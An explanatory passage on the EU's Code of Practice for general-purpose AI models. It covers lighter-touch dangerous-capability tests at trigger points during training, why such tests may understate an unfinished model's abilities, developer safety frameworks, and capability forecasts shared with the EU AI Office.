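The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to test models throughout their development. It applies to models with "systemic risk", and the EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this category. Marin's current run, one of the best-documented attempts at forecasting, will use only about a quarter of that. The code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the law in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could begin enforcing the law's rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

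Developers who sign the code must run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on elapsed time, training compute or the stage of development, among other things. If the results are worrying, the developer must test more widely or deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment. A full assessment is also required before the model goes on the market.

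An earlier, more specific wording, quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, suggested a milestone at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute. With a milestone at every fourfold increase, the last one could still come when the run had used little more than a quarter of its compute, before the cooldown and any late change of data. The magazine objects that finding out what a model can do is no longer quick or cheap.

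The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards for full ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises those standards, which include using the best available methods to bring out a model's abilities, such as fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and more computing time per task. A lighter test can therefore understate an unfinished model's abilities, both because the testers have not tried hard enough to bring them out and because the learning rate is still high. In AISI's simulations, models kept making progress as their budget rose to 100 million tokens. A low score on a quick test during training is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

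Developers also write their own rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In 2025, Anthropic said its policy required thorough testing before a release, and that it tested snapshots during training to inform the release decision. The company replaced the policy's framework in February 2026. According to its card for Mythos Preview, risk assessment now also informs decisions about whether to continue training.

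The EU code also asks for forecasts. For each systemic risk where it has defined tiers, a developer has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to state its assumptions and uncertainties. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, gets unredacted access to the document containing these estimates, so it can compare them with later models. One outcome can't show whether a developer was right to give a 30% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within a year, but the Office could judge the developer's record after many such estimates.
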